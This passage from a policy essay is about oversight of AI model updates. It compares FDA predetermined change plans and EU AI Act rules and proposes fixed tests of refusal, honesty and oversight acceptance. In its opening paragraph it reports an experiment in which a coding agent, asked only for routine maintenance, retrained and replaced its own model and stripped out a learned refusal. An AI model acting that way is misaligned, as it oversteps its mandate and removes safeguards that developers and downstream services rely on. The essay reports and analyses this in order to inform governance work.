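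OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make these updates. In a controlled experiment, however, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) found that a coding agent asked to do routine maintenance could retrain and replace the model it ran on without being told to. It also found that such an update could remove a learned refusal from every service using the model.

### Approving changes in advance

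Regulators of other products already have a way to let software change without reviewing every update. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another review.

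In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled software to include three things in a plan for updates. The maker first describes each intended modification, including whether it will happen automatically and whether it will be the same on every device. It then sets out how it will gather data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together. The updates must not change the device's intended use. For example, a maker might be allowed to retrain a program that looks for tumours on images from a new scanner, provided that the program still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

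The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the law's requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial when the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately and does not require this kind of assessment for them, though a high-risk product built on one would need it.

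Both schemes suit a product with a known intended use. The tumour program has one kind of output, and doctors can check whether it is right. A general-purpose model has no comparable intended use, and changing its behaviour in one use can affect its behaviour in others.

A list of permitted subjects would therefore offer little assurance. "Business skills" and "resisting scams" would have looked like reasonable entries, and experts are bad at predicting side effects from the training data. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it might well have put that kind of update on the list.

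A list of permitted results is more promising. The developer could allow any update that leaves the model still passing fixed tests of refusal, honesty and acceptance of oversight, with its results compared to those of the version that evaluators originally examined. This resembles the FDA's pass marks, but passing set tests is not enough, since GPT-4o also passed the ones OpenAI had set for it. The plan would also need some tests that the update was not trained to do better on, and experienced testers would need the power to stop a release because they suspected a problem. It could still miss a change in any value that nobody had thought to test.

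The developer of a narrower product, such as CodeBot, could combine the two kinds of list. The plan might allow CodeBot to store function names and changes from official documentation as text, as long as its refusals and the security of its code stayed within set limits. The plan would not list users' reactions to refusals, so learning from them would require a full evaluation. This would cover much of what a coding assistant needs to know about new software, but hardly any of the skill it might gain from practice.

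Removing something from a model's training would need as much scrutiny as adding something. Anthropic dropped the business training to make its model more honest, but the new version was easier to cheat.
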